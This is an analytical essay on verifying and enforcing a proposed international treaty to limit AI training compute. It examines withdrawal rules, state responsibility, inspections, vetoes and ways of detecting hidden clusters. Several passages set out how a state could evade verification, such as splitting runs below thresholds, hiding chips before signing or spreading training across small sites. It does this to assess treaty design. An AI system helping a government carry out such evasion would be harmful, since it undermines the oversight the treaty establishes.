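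A state that gave notice of withdrawal but kept its chips would be in breach by the time it left, and leaving would not cancel its responsibility. A state that had given up everything would be free under treaty law to restart its programme, but it would first need new chips. However, a government leaving in order to race would have little reason to disarm first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme, even though that meant sanctions.

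Scher and colleagues therefore mention physical safeguards that negotiators could add. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require approval from several parties to keep working, or parties could place important computers in third countries, where others could seize them if the owner withdrew. The draft includes none of these safeguards. They would make withdrawal less attractive, but a state would have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

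A government might also try to leave the treaty without giving notice by arguing that circumstances had changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Fast progress in AI would hardly meet this test, because it is the reason for having the treaty and the draft includes a procedure for adjusting the limits. A state also could not rely on a change that its own breach had caused.

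### States that never joined

A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. A non-party could therefore build AGI openly without breaching the treaty, however dangerous the project.

The MIRI draft nevertheless treats the development of ASI anywhere as a threat to all parties. Parties would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against it in non-party states. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military attack, against parties and non-parties alike. Parties can agree not to retaliate for such an action, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that has not joined. Any justification for attacking that country would have to come from other law, such as the right of self-defence.

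Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest it could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is also not fully bound by it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention only bars that state from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. This gap matters more for AI than for most weapons, because the MIRI draft lets states keep and run models that existed before it took effect. A government could sign, rush through one very large training run, and then ratify with the finished model counted as an existing one. Other states could object under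 Article 18, but they would have no agreed numerical limit to cite and no inspectors on site. A freeze on large training runs from the day of signature would solve most of the problem.

### When a company's work counts as the state's

Companies do most of the work towards AGI, so a government accused of a breach might reply that a private laboratory was responsible. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules for when a state is responsible. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and although its articles are not a treaty, lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations.

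The conduct of ministries, armed forces and other state organs always counts as the state's, as does that of companies when they exercise governmental powers under national law. This is true even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government could not escape responsibility by blaming a general who ordered the army's computer centre to train an illegal model.

An ordinary company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It also counts if the government later adopts the conduct as its own. If a government discovered an illegal model in a private laboratory, publicly endorsed the project and used the model, it could become responsible for the original training run.

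A company's training run is not attributed to a state merely because the state funds or owns the company. The International Law Commission treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public powers or the government uses its control to bring about the particular result. If a government subsidised an AI company and the managers then decided to exceed the treaty's limit, the run would not normally be attributed to the state, but it would be if officials had ordered it. Such an order could be very hard to prove, because it can be given in a private conversation.

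An AI treaty can avoid much of this difficulty by making inaction a breach, since international law holds states responsible for omissions as well as actions. Under the MIRI draft, a party must not permit any company or other body within its jurisdiction to train above the limits, and must halt and report any illegal run it discovers. A government that knowingly let such a run continue would be violating its own obligation, and nobody would need to prove that it had ordered the run. It would then matter much less whether American protection of private laboratories amounts to a national AGI programme, because Washington would have to stop the laboratories from crossing the limits in either case.

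The draft is less clear about whether a state is in breach when its government did not know about illegal training. The duty not to "permit" such training suggests that a state is at fault only if it knew, or should have known. But the first article requires each party to prevent all development of ASI within its borders, which sounds like a guarantee. On that stricter reading, a state would be in breach as soon as a company evaded its police, however hard they had tried to stop it. The milder reading would probably work better, because governments would be reluctant to report an illegal run if doing so meant admitting a breach.

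Work can also cross borders. A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third. If the work was prohibited research, each of the three governments would have to stop the part that takes place on its own territory.

### Military systems, near misses and old models

The MIRI draft also covers military data centres, so a navy could not train a very large general model for planning campaigns, though it could freely train a small system to recognise submarines. Proving compliance is harder, because armed forces do not want foreign inspectors in their computer rooms. Sensitive sites would face lighter checks, but if these left the technical body unsure that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. A state could keep military secrets without being in breach,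 but if it kept too many it might lose the use of its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may see the special treatment of sensitive sites as unfair.

A training run just below the limit, say 9 × 10^23 FLOP, is lawful if the state declares it and both the American and the Chinese inspectors approve it. Under the draft, a run's total is the actual number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a state cannot halve its total on paper by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

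Splitting a run into pieces is a more serious problem, because the draft has no express rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A laboratory could improve an old model in fifty sessions of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each small enough to need no permission. Together they would come to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the limit on post-training. An inspector could argue that the fifty sessions are a single training run, and the duty of good faith supports this reading. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence to the draft saying that such sessions count together.

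A government can normally run as many copies of an old model as it likes without breaking the law. Running a model does not change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the draft does not count better prompting as training either. But the government would be in breach if it used the copies for prohibited research, such as finding cheaper ways to train general models, because the ban applies whether people or machines do the research. This would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing one is working on.

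### Why the draft presumes the worst

The draft permits Protective Actions only against activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI. It presumes that work has this aim if it violates the draft's limits on training and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it. An accuser therefore needs to show only that these two conditions are met, and does not have to prove what a secretive government wanted.

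The draft has no procedure for rebutting the presumption. If a group of hospitals trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking first, the project would count under the treaty as an attempt to build ASI, even though the technical body might well have permitted the run on request. This is harsh, but it gives everyone a strong reason to ask for permission.

The presumption has a gap because it depends only on the training limits. Hidden chips and prohibited research violate other articles, so an accuser who had found only a secret data centre would still need evidence of its purpose before taking Protective Action. The wording is also unclear about smaller runs. A university that failed to report a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have broken a rule in the article on training, but it is doubtful whether it would have exceeded a "limit". If it had, the treaty would presume that the university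 was building ASI, which is absurd. The requirement that Protective Actions be necessary and proportionate should prevent the worst results of that reading.

### How a finding is reached

Any party may raise a concern about another by notifying the suspected state and sending copies to the council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital technology spreads quickly.

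If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the council, which may ask the technical body for more documents or hold closed technical sessions. It may also order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from other parties could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the accuser both have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved names, which should make it harder for a government to reject every candidate on arrival. No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

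The council then determines whether there was a violation. If it finds one, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft does not provide for a court or an appeal.

These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a large cluster is faster. Ten thousand H100s at half of peak speed perform about 4.95 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach the limit for new models in

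10^24 ÷ (4.95 × 10^18) ≈ 202,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

A state could therefore finish an illegal run before its answer to the first complaint was due. The limit is deliberately low, so that run would not necessarily produce AGI. The same cluster would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26. If AGI needs training on that larger scale, the procedure could interrupt a national programme long before it succeeded.

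### Can the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the treaty. They are the only two members of the council, which needs consensus for challenge inspections and all its other active decisions, and the accused member keeps its vote. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, which could include an order to switch off chips in its own military data centres. Either could also prevent an inspection in another country it wanted to shield.

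The veto is mainly a problem for undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide an AGI programme. Parties accept continuous monitoring at their declared clusters when they join, so inspectors would not need a new vote each time they entered one.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each keep their own verification effort, based on their intelligence services. The technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. A party could also take Protective Action based on credible evidence, without waiting for the council to find a violation, although the council would review the action. In practice, each country would decide for itself whether the other was cheating.

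There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who previously led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification between the two countries is impossible, and that a pact should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is in each side's interest. By her standard, the veto need not ruin the treaty. If one country presented good evidence and the other refused an inspection, the refusal would increase suspicion and could bring sanctions or worse.

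But a government might refuse an inspection for an innocent reason, such as the suspected building containing a codebreaking centre or weapons laboratory that no government would open to its main rival. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence, much of which it could not publish without exposing its sources. Separate verification can convince the country that carries it out, but it doesn't produce a finding that persuades others to join in sanctions.

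It also does little for the other parties. India or France could request an inspection of a Chinese or American site, but neither would have a vote, and the draft does not guarantee them access to all of the technical body's information. If the United States and China chose to overlook each other's programmes, no other party could force an inspection.

Even for the two leading countries, the rule on sharing information could be counterproductive. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a secret data centre in China, the draft would protect the engineer's identity but require the body to give all relevant information to both Washington and Beijing. The Chinese government would have time to clear the site and might be able to identify the engineer from the details of the report, so an informant would be safer going straight to the Americans.

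The earlier version of the draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no veto. Eight votes on its fifteen-member council would be enough to approve an inspection of any party, including the United States or China. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members. According to the notes to that version, governments might not want to give an international body so much authority, or might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. The treaty needs both the United States and China, and they may not join without a veto.

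Another solution would be to keep the council of two but stop each member from voting on inspections of its own sites. Each country could then demand to see suspected sites in the other, up to the yearly limit. This would resemble the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow more than an international agency. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The yearly limit would offer some protection against harassment, so this change seems less demanding than giving the decision to thirteen other states.

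### Chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards

The MIRI team modelled its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each of its 193 parties the right to request an inspection of any site in another party to resolve questions about compliance. The convention has its own executive council, which can recommend measures such as sanctions after serious violations and brings such cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The convention also encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate.

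Scher and colleagues suggest that their council could refer cases to the UN in the same way. This would help against most countries but add little against the United States or China, because either country, if accused, could first block the referral and then use its veto in the Security Council.

Nuclear safeguards depend more on a permanent international staff. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and in many countries its inspectors can also visit other places to look for undeclared material. Governments also give it evidence. They provided satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence from member states led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium.

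An international agency has an advantage over two separate national efforts because it can examine the evidence and make an accusation in its own name. When one country accuses its rival, others may suspect a political motive. The agency still cannot enter a building if the government refuses, and North Korea eventually left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But other states at least have an independent account of what inspectors asked for and what the government withheld.

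### The dispute that ended the INF treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what can happen without such an agency. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear delivery systems with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons, and each was responsible for verifying the other's compliance. Under the treaty, inspections at former missile production sites ended after thirteen years, well before the United States and Russia disagreed over a Russian missile, the 9M729.

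The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. No international body had the power to make a binding finding on whether Russia's 9M729 missile was illegal, so the dispute was still unresolved when the treaty ended. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for leaving verification to the individual parties. The precedent is fair, but it also supports critics of that arrangement, because American intelligence convinced Washington to leave but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

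The parties to an AI treaty would have less time for such a dispute. Six years passed between the American withdrawal and the Russian announcement, long enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100s to do nearly 10^27 FLOP of training.

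## Could a state hide the computers it needs?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want methods that would very probably expose a violation before the state gained a meaningful advantage. By this standard, present methods do fairly well against a single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents but badly against one with 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how much computing power AGI would need, which nobody knows.

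Inspectors who check everything in a state's declared data centres still have to rule out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task, as does *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. A secret programme has to acquire, house, power and cool its chips, and employ people to run them. Each step leaves evidence, but other states can see some of it only with the host government's help.

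### Chip purchases and factory output

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip or its main parts. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories needed to make AI chips at fewer than twenty. The governments of the countries where these companies operate can count most chips as they leave the factory, and they don't need the buyer's permission.

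Governments can also track chip sales. Wasil and colleagues list customs records and financial intelligence among the methods a state can use on its own. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, other governments would have reason to ask where the rest had gone. The US State Department already does something similar for arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check foreign buyers before and after shipment.

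Sales records become less useful once somebody has resold or smuggled a chip, and they do not cover chips that a state makes for itself. Inspectors would need China's permission to count a Chinese factory's output. Without it, other governments would have to estimate production from the machines and materials the factory imports.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because such a factory is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If parties monitored all the known factories, any hidden chips would have to come from the stock that existed when the treaty began, so searching for them would be one large task at the start. But a government that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to put chips aside before it signed.

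### How many chips are missing from the count?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips a state could be hiding, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of known smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

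The largest hidden cluster, if there is one, is probably much smaller than this bound. One government would have to collect all of the missing chips to reach it, and many of them may belong to ordinary firms that nobody has looked into.

The bound is not strict, however, because it counts a chip as accounted for once somebody knows its owner. An owner can move its chips, and a government that controls the owner can order it to. Epoch's separate catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites that show up in public sources, had locations for about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the world's total. Far more chips have a known owner than a known location. A register of clusters like the one in the MIRI draft, checked by inspectors, would close much of that gap.

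The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly because most are in giant data centres and because Nvidia and TSMC have customer records. The estimate assumes that both governments order their companies to cooperate, and nobody has tried it. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips by Epoch's count, which would be a formidable cluster if a single government held them all.

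### Construction and heat

Any government with satellites, or the money to buy commercial images, can look for data centres without asking the host state. Independent researchers do this too. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the expansion of the largest sites.

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so rows of them next to such a small building would look odd.

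Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, and their air conditioning looks like that of an ordinary shop or office.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre in his sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and more analysts, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

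Satellites can also measure heat directly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising because computers produce a lot of heat, which is difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest a working data centre might stand out because its temperature hardly changes between day and night. But they doubt images could show whether a data centre is used for AI, and think analysts may struggle even to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Satellites are therefore most useful for finding buildings to investigate.

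Investigators then need to get closer, which is harder without the host's consent. Drones and aircraft show finer detail, but a state can close its airspace to them. Ground sensors can detect the vibration and noise of cooling equipment, but only near the site, so investigators can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that, for sites in unusual places, several kinds of surveillance work best together and observers are most likely to notice a site during construction.

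### Electricity

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Few buildings of any kind use that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study that put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably missed some in China and some that companies run for themselves.

A data centre training AI also draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings need much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. The electricity company could see a steady load of 10 MW, but it could not tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI.

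The electricity company has the best records of power use, and other states can see them only with the host government's cooperation or through a spy. Electricity use is therefore a poor signal when the government controls the grid. It is more useful combined with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Economists have made similar comparisons to question China's official growth figures.

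Power use will probably become a weaker signal over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues for five years, the same amount of computing will need about a tenth of the power. The draw of a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would fall from 130 MW to about 12 MW, close to the level below which Clymer's classifier stopped working.

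Shortages of electrical equipment might also reveal a programme. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that predicts longer delivery times for generators and transformers made in China and treats them as a sign that China is quietly keeping the equipment for its own sites. Other governments could observe the delays without China's help, since they would be among the customers waiting. But the delays would be weak evidence, because deliveries also slow down when data centres are being built around the world.

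### Staff

A secret programme has to recruit from a small pool of specialists. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch these people and try to recruit informants among them. They can do this without the host state's consent, but international inspectors would need its consent to interview its scientists.

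Large clusters also need technicians on site. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many faults in such clusters require somebody to replace a part, clean a connector or plug a cable back in. A state could limit how many researchers know about a project, but it would have more trouble running a large cluster without maintenance workers.

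Baker and colleagues give more weight to people than to satellite images. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence make up three of their six layers of verification, while satellite images are only a supplement. They say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site employs fewer people, so this kind of evidence also shrinks with the size of the programme.

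### One large site or many small ones

A state could divide its chips among several sites, because developers have learned to train a single model across multiple data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among twenty sites of 5,000 each, with each site needing about 6 MW. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each of these clusters. The training would be less efficient, but even if it cost 30 per cent more, a government determined to break the treaty could afford it.

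Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips from the factory onwards and searching for secret buildings. They prefer tracking chips because chips come from a few known places, while a 6 MW building could be almost anywhere.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes, more hopefully, that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. The two views can be reconciled, because hiding one site is much easier than hiding twenty. If each site had a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, and the chances were independent, all twenty would stay hidden only about 12 per cent of the time. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A competent security service would protect all twenty sites, which helps the state, but the sites would also share suppliers and staff, so finding one might lead investigators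 to the others.

Neither view has much practical evidence behind it, because no government is known to have tried to hide a frontier training run. Koopmanschap and Barten are cautious for the same reason. They say that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 if a state actively tries to hide it.

### How long would a breakout take?

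Hiding the computers is only useful if they stay hidden until the training is done. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about 2.3 days, but a model at the frontier takes far longer. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run of that size, again at half of peak speed, the 10,000 H100s would need

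5 × 10^26 ÷ (4.95 × 10^18) ≈ 101 million seconds, or about 3.2 years.

With 100,000 H100s, the time falls to about 117 days. These are minimum times for a single successful run. A real programme would also have to build the site, run experiments and repeat whatever went wrong. Grok 4 is not an AGI, so a state might need considerably more computing power than Grok 4 did.

The table combines these times with the assessments by Koopmanschap and Barten. The power figure for the largest site comes from Scher and Thiergart.

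| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | If the state does not try to hide it | If the state tries to hide it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside | 234 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Harder still | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Nobody can rule it out | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
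| 100,000 | 130 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule it out | 5.6 hours | 117 days |

The sites that are easiest to hide would take too long to produce a frontier model by present methods. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI limit within a month, but it would have to stay secret for decades to match Grok 4's training compute. Other states would have a good chance of finding a cluster large enough to do that within a few months.

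### What this means for the limit

The lower the limit, the smaller the cluster inspectors have to find. A state needs only about 64 H100s running at half of peak speed to exceed 10^24 FLOP within a year. It needs about 64,000 to exceed 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding 64,000 chips in one place but almost no chance of finding 64.

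The higher limit, which this seems to favour, leaves less time to respond. If AGI needs about 10^27 FLOP, a state that has just broken the higher limit has already succeeded, whereas with a limit of 10^24 it would be in breach after a thousandth of the work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues more generally that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

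A low limit can be worth having even if inspectors miss many small violations. A state's programme would break the treaty while still small, and would have to grow much larger, and so more visible, before it became really dangerous. The MIRI draft also makes an undeclared cluster a breach in itself, so other states could object before training began.

This advantage will shrink if training methods keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a model as capable as Grok 4 would need about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s could train it in 43 days instead of 3.2 years. A state could then train such a model at a site that is fairly hard to find, instead of the larger site it would need today, which is hard to hide. The MIRI draft restricts research into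 better training methods for this reason.

It is harder to say how quickly other states would find a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether a method would work at each size, but do not estimate how long the search would take. In its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. That judgement assumes that two governments work together to control chips, and the chance could be much higher under a treaty with weaker controls. A reader of the group's blog objected that China could gain from such a deal even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States.

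### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

States have concealed banned programmes for years in other fields. The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans such weapons, but it built a very large biological weapons programme anyway. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the convention had no inspectors who could settle the question. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

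Iraq hid its work on a nuclear bomb from international inspectors during the 1980s. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq had relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method from the Manhattan Project that other countries had abandoned as inefficient.

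Both cases are discouraging for an AI treaty. In the Soviet case, suspicion came about a decade before good evidence, and the evidence came from a person rather than a satellite. In Iraq, regular visits to declared buildings created false confidence about the rest of the country. Iraq also accepted an inefficient method, and a state that wanted AGI badly enough might likewise accept older chips or scattered sites.

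But the equipment for an AI programme is much easier to count than the equipment for biological weapons. Daley discusses research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missiles in silos. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors learn little from finding one, whereas a missile silo is large, fixed and hard to confuse with anything else. Daley places AI clusters between the two. A cluster's purpose is hard to establish because it can serve companies, scientists and the army, but it contains thousands of chips from a handful of factories. Epoch has traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners, which nobody could have done with fermenters.

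However, a state would need to hide an AI programme for less time. The Soviet Union had to protect its secret for well over a decade, and Iraq for most of one. A government that had installed 100,000 H100s without being noticed would need to hide them for only about four more months to complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4. Western intelligence eventually uncovered the Soviet programme, but if it took as long to discover a secret AGI programme, it might be years too late.

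### Could the United States verify Chinese commitments?

In September 2026 David Sacks, one of Trump's leading AI advisers, argued on Fox News that the United States could not check whether China was keeping a promise on AI. He contrasted this with the Cold War and said, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

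This claim does not hold for every possible commitment. If China promised not to operate very large undeclared clusters, the United States could search for them by satellite without Chinese permission. It and its allies could compare what they found with records of chip sales and imported factory equipment, and their intelligence agencies could look for the people involved. These methods would not find everything, but they would make it risky to hide a cluster large enough to train a frontier model within months.

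Sacks has a stronger case about small clusters. The United States could not reliably find a few thousand chips in an ordinary building in China, and satellites would not show what Chinese researchers were working on. If Beijing promised to stay below 10^24 FLOP everywhere, American officials could not honestly promise to detect every breach. He would also be right to say that the tools are not ready, since most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart describe would need years of further research. Scher and Thiergart do think that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, but only with strong political will and some participation by the countries being monitored.

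Nuclear verification was also incomplete, so the contrast with the Cold War is weaker than Sacks suggests. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have had to check suspicious cases because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The numbers each side proposed reflected how much uncertainty it would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, but it stopped the parties from testing in the atmosphere, where violations were much easier to detect.

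An AI treaty could follow the same course and begin with very large clusters. Sacks could reply that a single missed violation matters more with AI. A few secret underground tests would not have given either side a decisive advantage, but one secret AGI might. This is a serious reason to demand better detection, but the same risk exists without a treaty, since China could then build the same cluster openly. Washington can also improve its own monitoring before it signs anything. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

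## Could a state cheat in declared data centres or in research?

When a state declares its chips, inspectors learn where they are but not what they compute. A state can use the same H100s to answer questions from the public in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Scher and Thiergart point out that both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic, which makes them hard to tell apart at the chip level. Inspectors could still police declared sites fairly well if the state lets them in and agrees to switch off any chips they cannot verify. Research would be much harder to police, because a small team can look for better training methods without a large computer.

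### Accounting for the chips' time

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors at a declared data centre have to establish that the operator's account of the work is true, that the work it describes is lawful, and that the chips did no other substantial work. A weakness in any one of these checks weakens the whole system, since a state that meant to cheat would do so where the risk was lowest.

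To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors would use a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. They estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and ask whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. At a big site, even a small remainder matters. A hundred thousand H100s at half of peak speed perform about 4.95 × 10^19 operations a second, so in 30 days they perform

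4.95 × 10^19 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP.

One per cent of that is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for any training run. Inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of the work could rule out a secret frontier model but not a breach of the draft.

An honest operator's records may also differ from the amount of computation its chips performed, because chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator reports as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference involves no cheating, but it is five times the draft's limit.

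### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model and running a finished one often produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, which sensors outside the chips can record. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings alone would be reliable against a well-funded government. They have more confidence in a method where inspectors first read the code while the chips do approved work, record the pattern of power use, and later check that it hasn't changed. They think this could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would see the code only for short periods, but would have to return whenever the operator changed its software substantially.

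Limits on the network are simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that run a finished chatbot mostly send out text, which needs far less capacity. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising checks because it uses existing equipment, could be ready within a year and does not require anyone to see the code. But it might block some lawful services, such as image or video processing, and it would become less useful if developers learned to train over slower connections.

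Network limits also work much better when the cap on training is high. A single group of 128 H100s running at half of peak speed would need about 250 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, but only about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP. So these limits could show that a site is not training a frontier model, but not that it is complying with the MIRI draft.

### Repeating samples of declared work

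Inspectors could also check an operator's account by repeating part of the training. The operator would keep a detailed log of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would choose a few short stretches of the run, repeat each one from the saved copy at its start, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. This takes far less computing power than the original run, and it can confirm almost any property of the run, including its size, the data and the design of the model.

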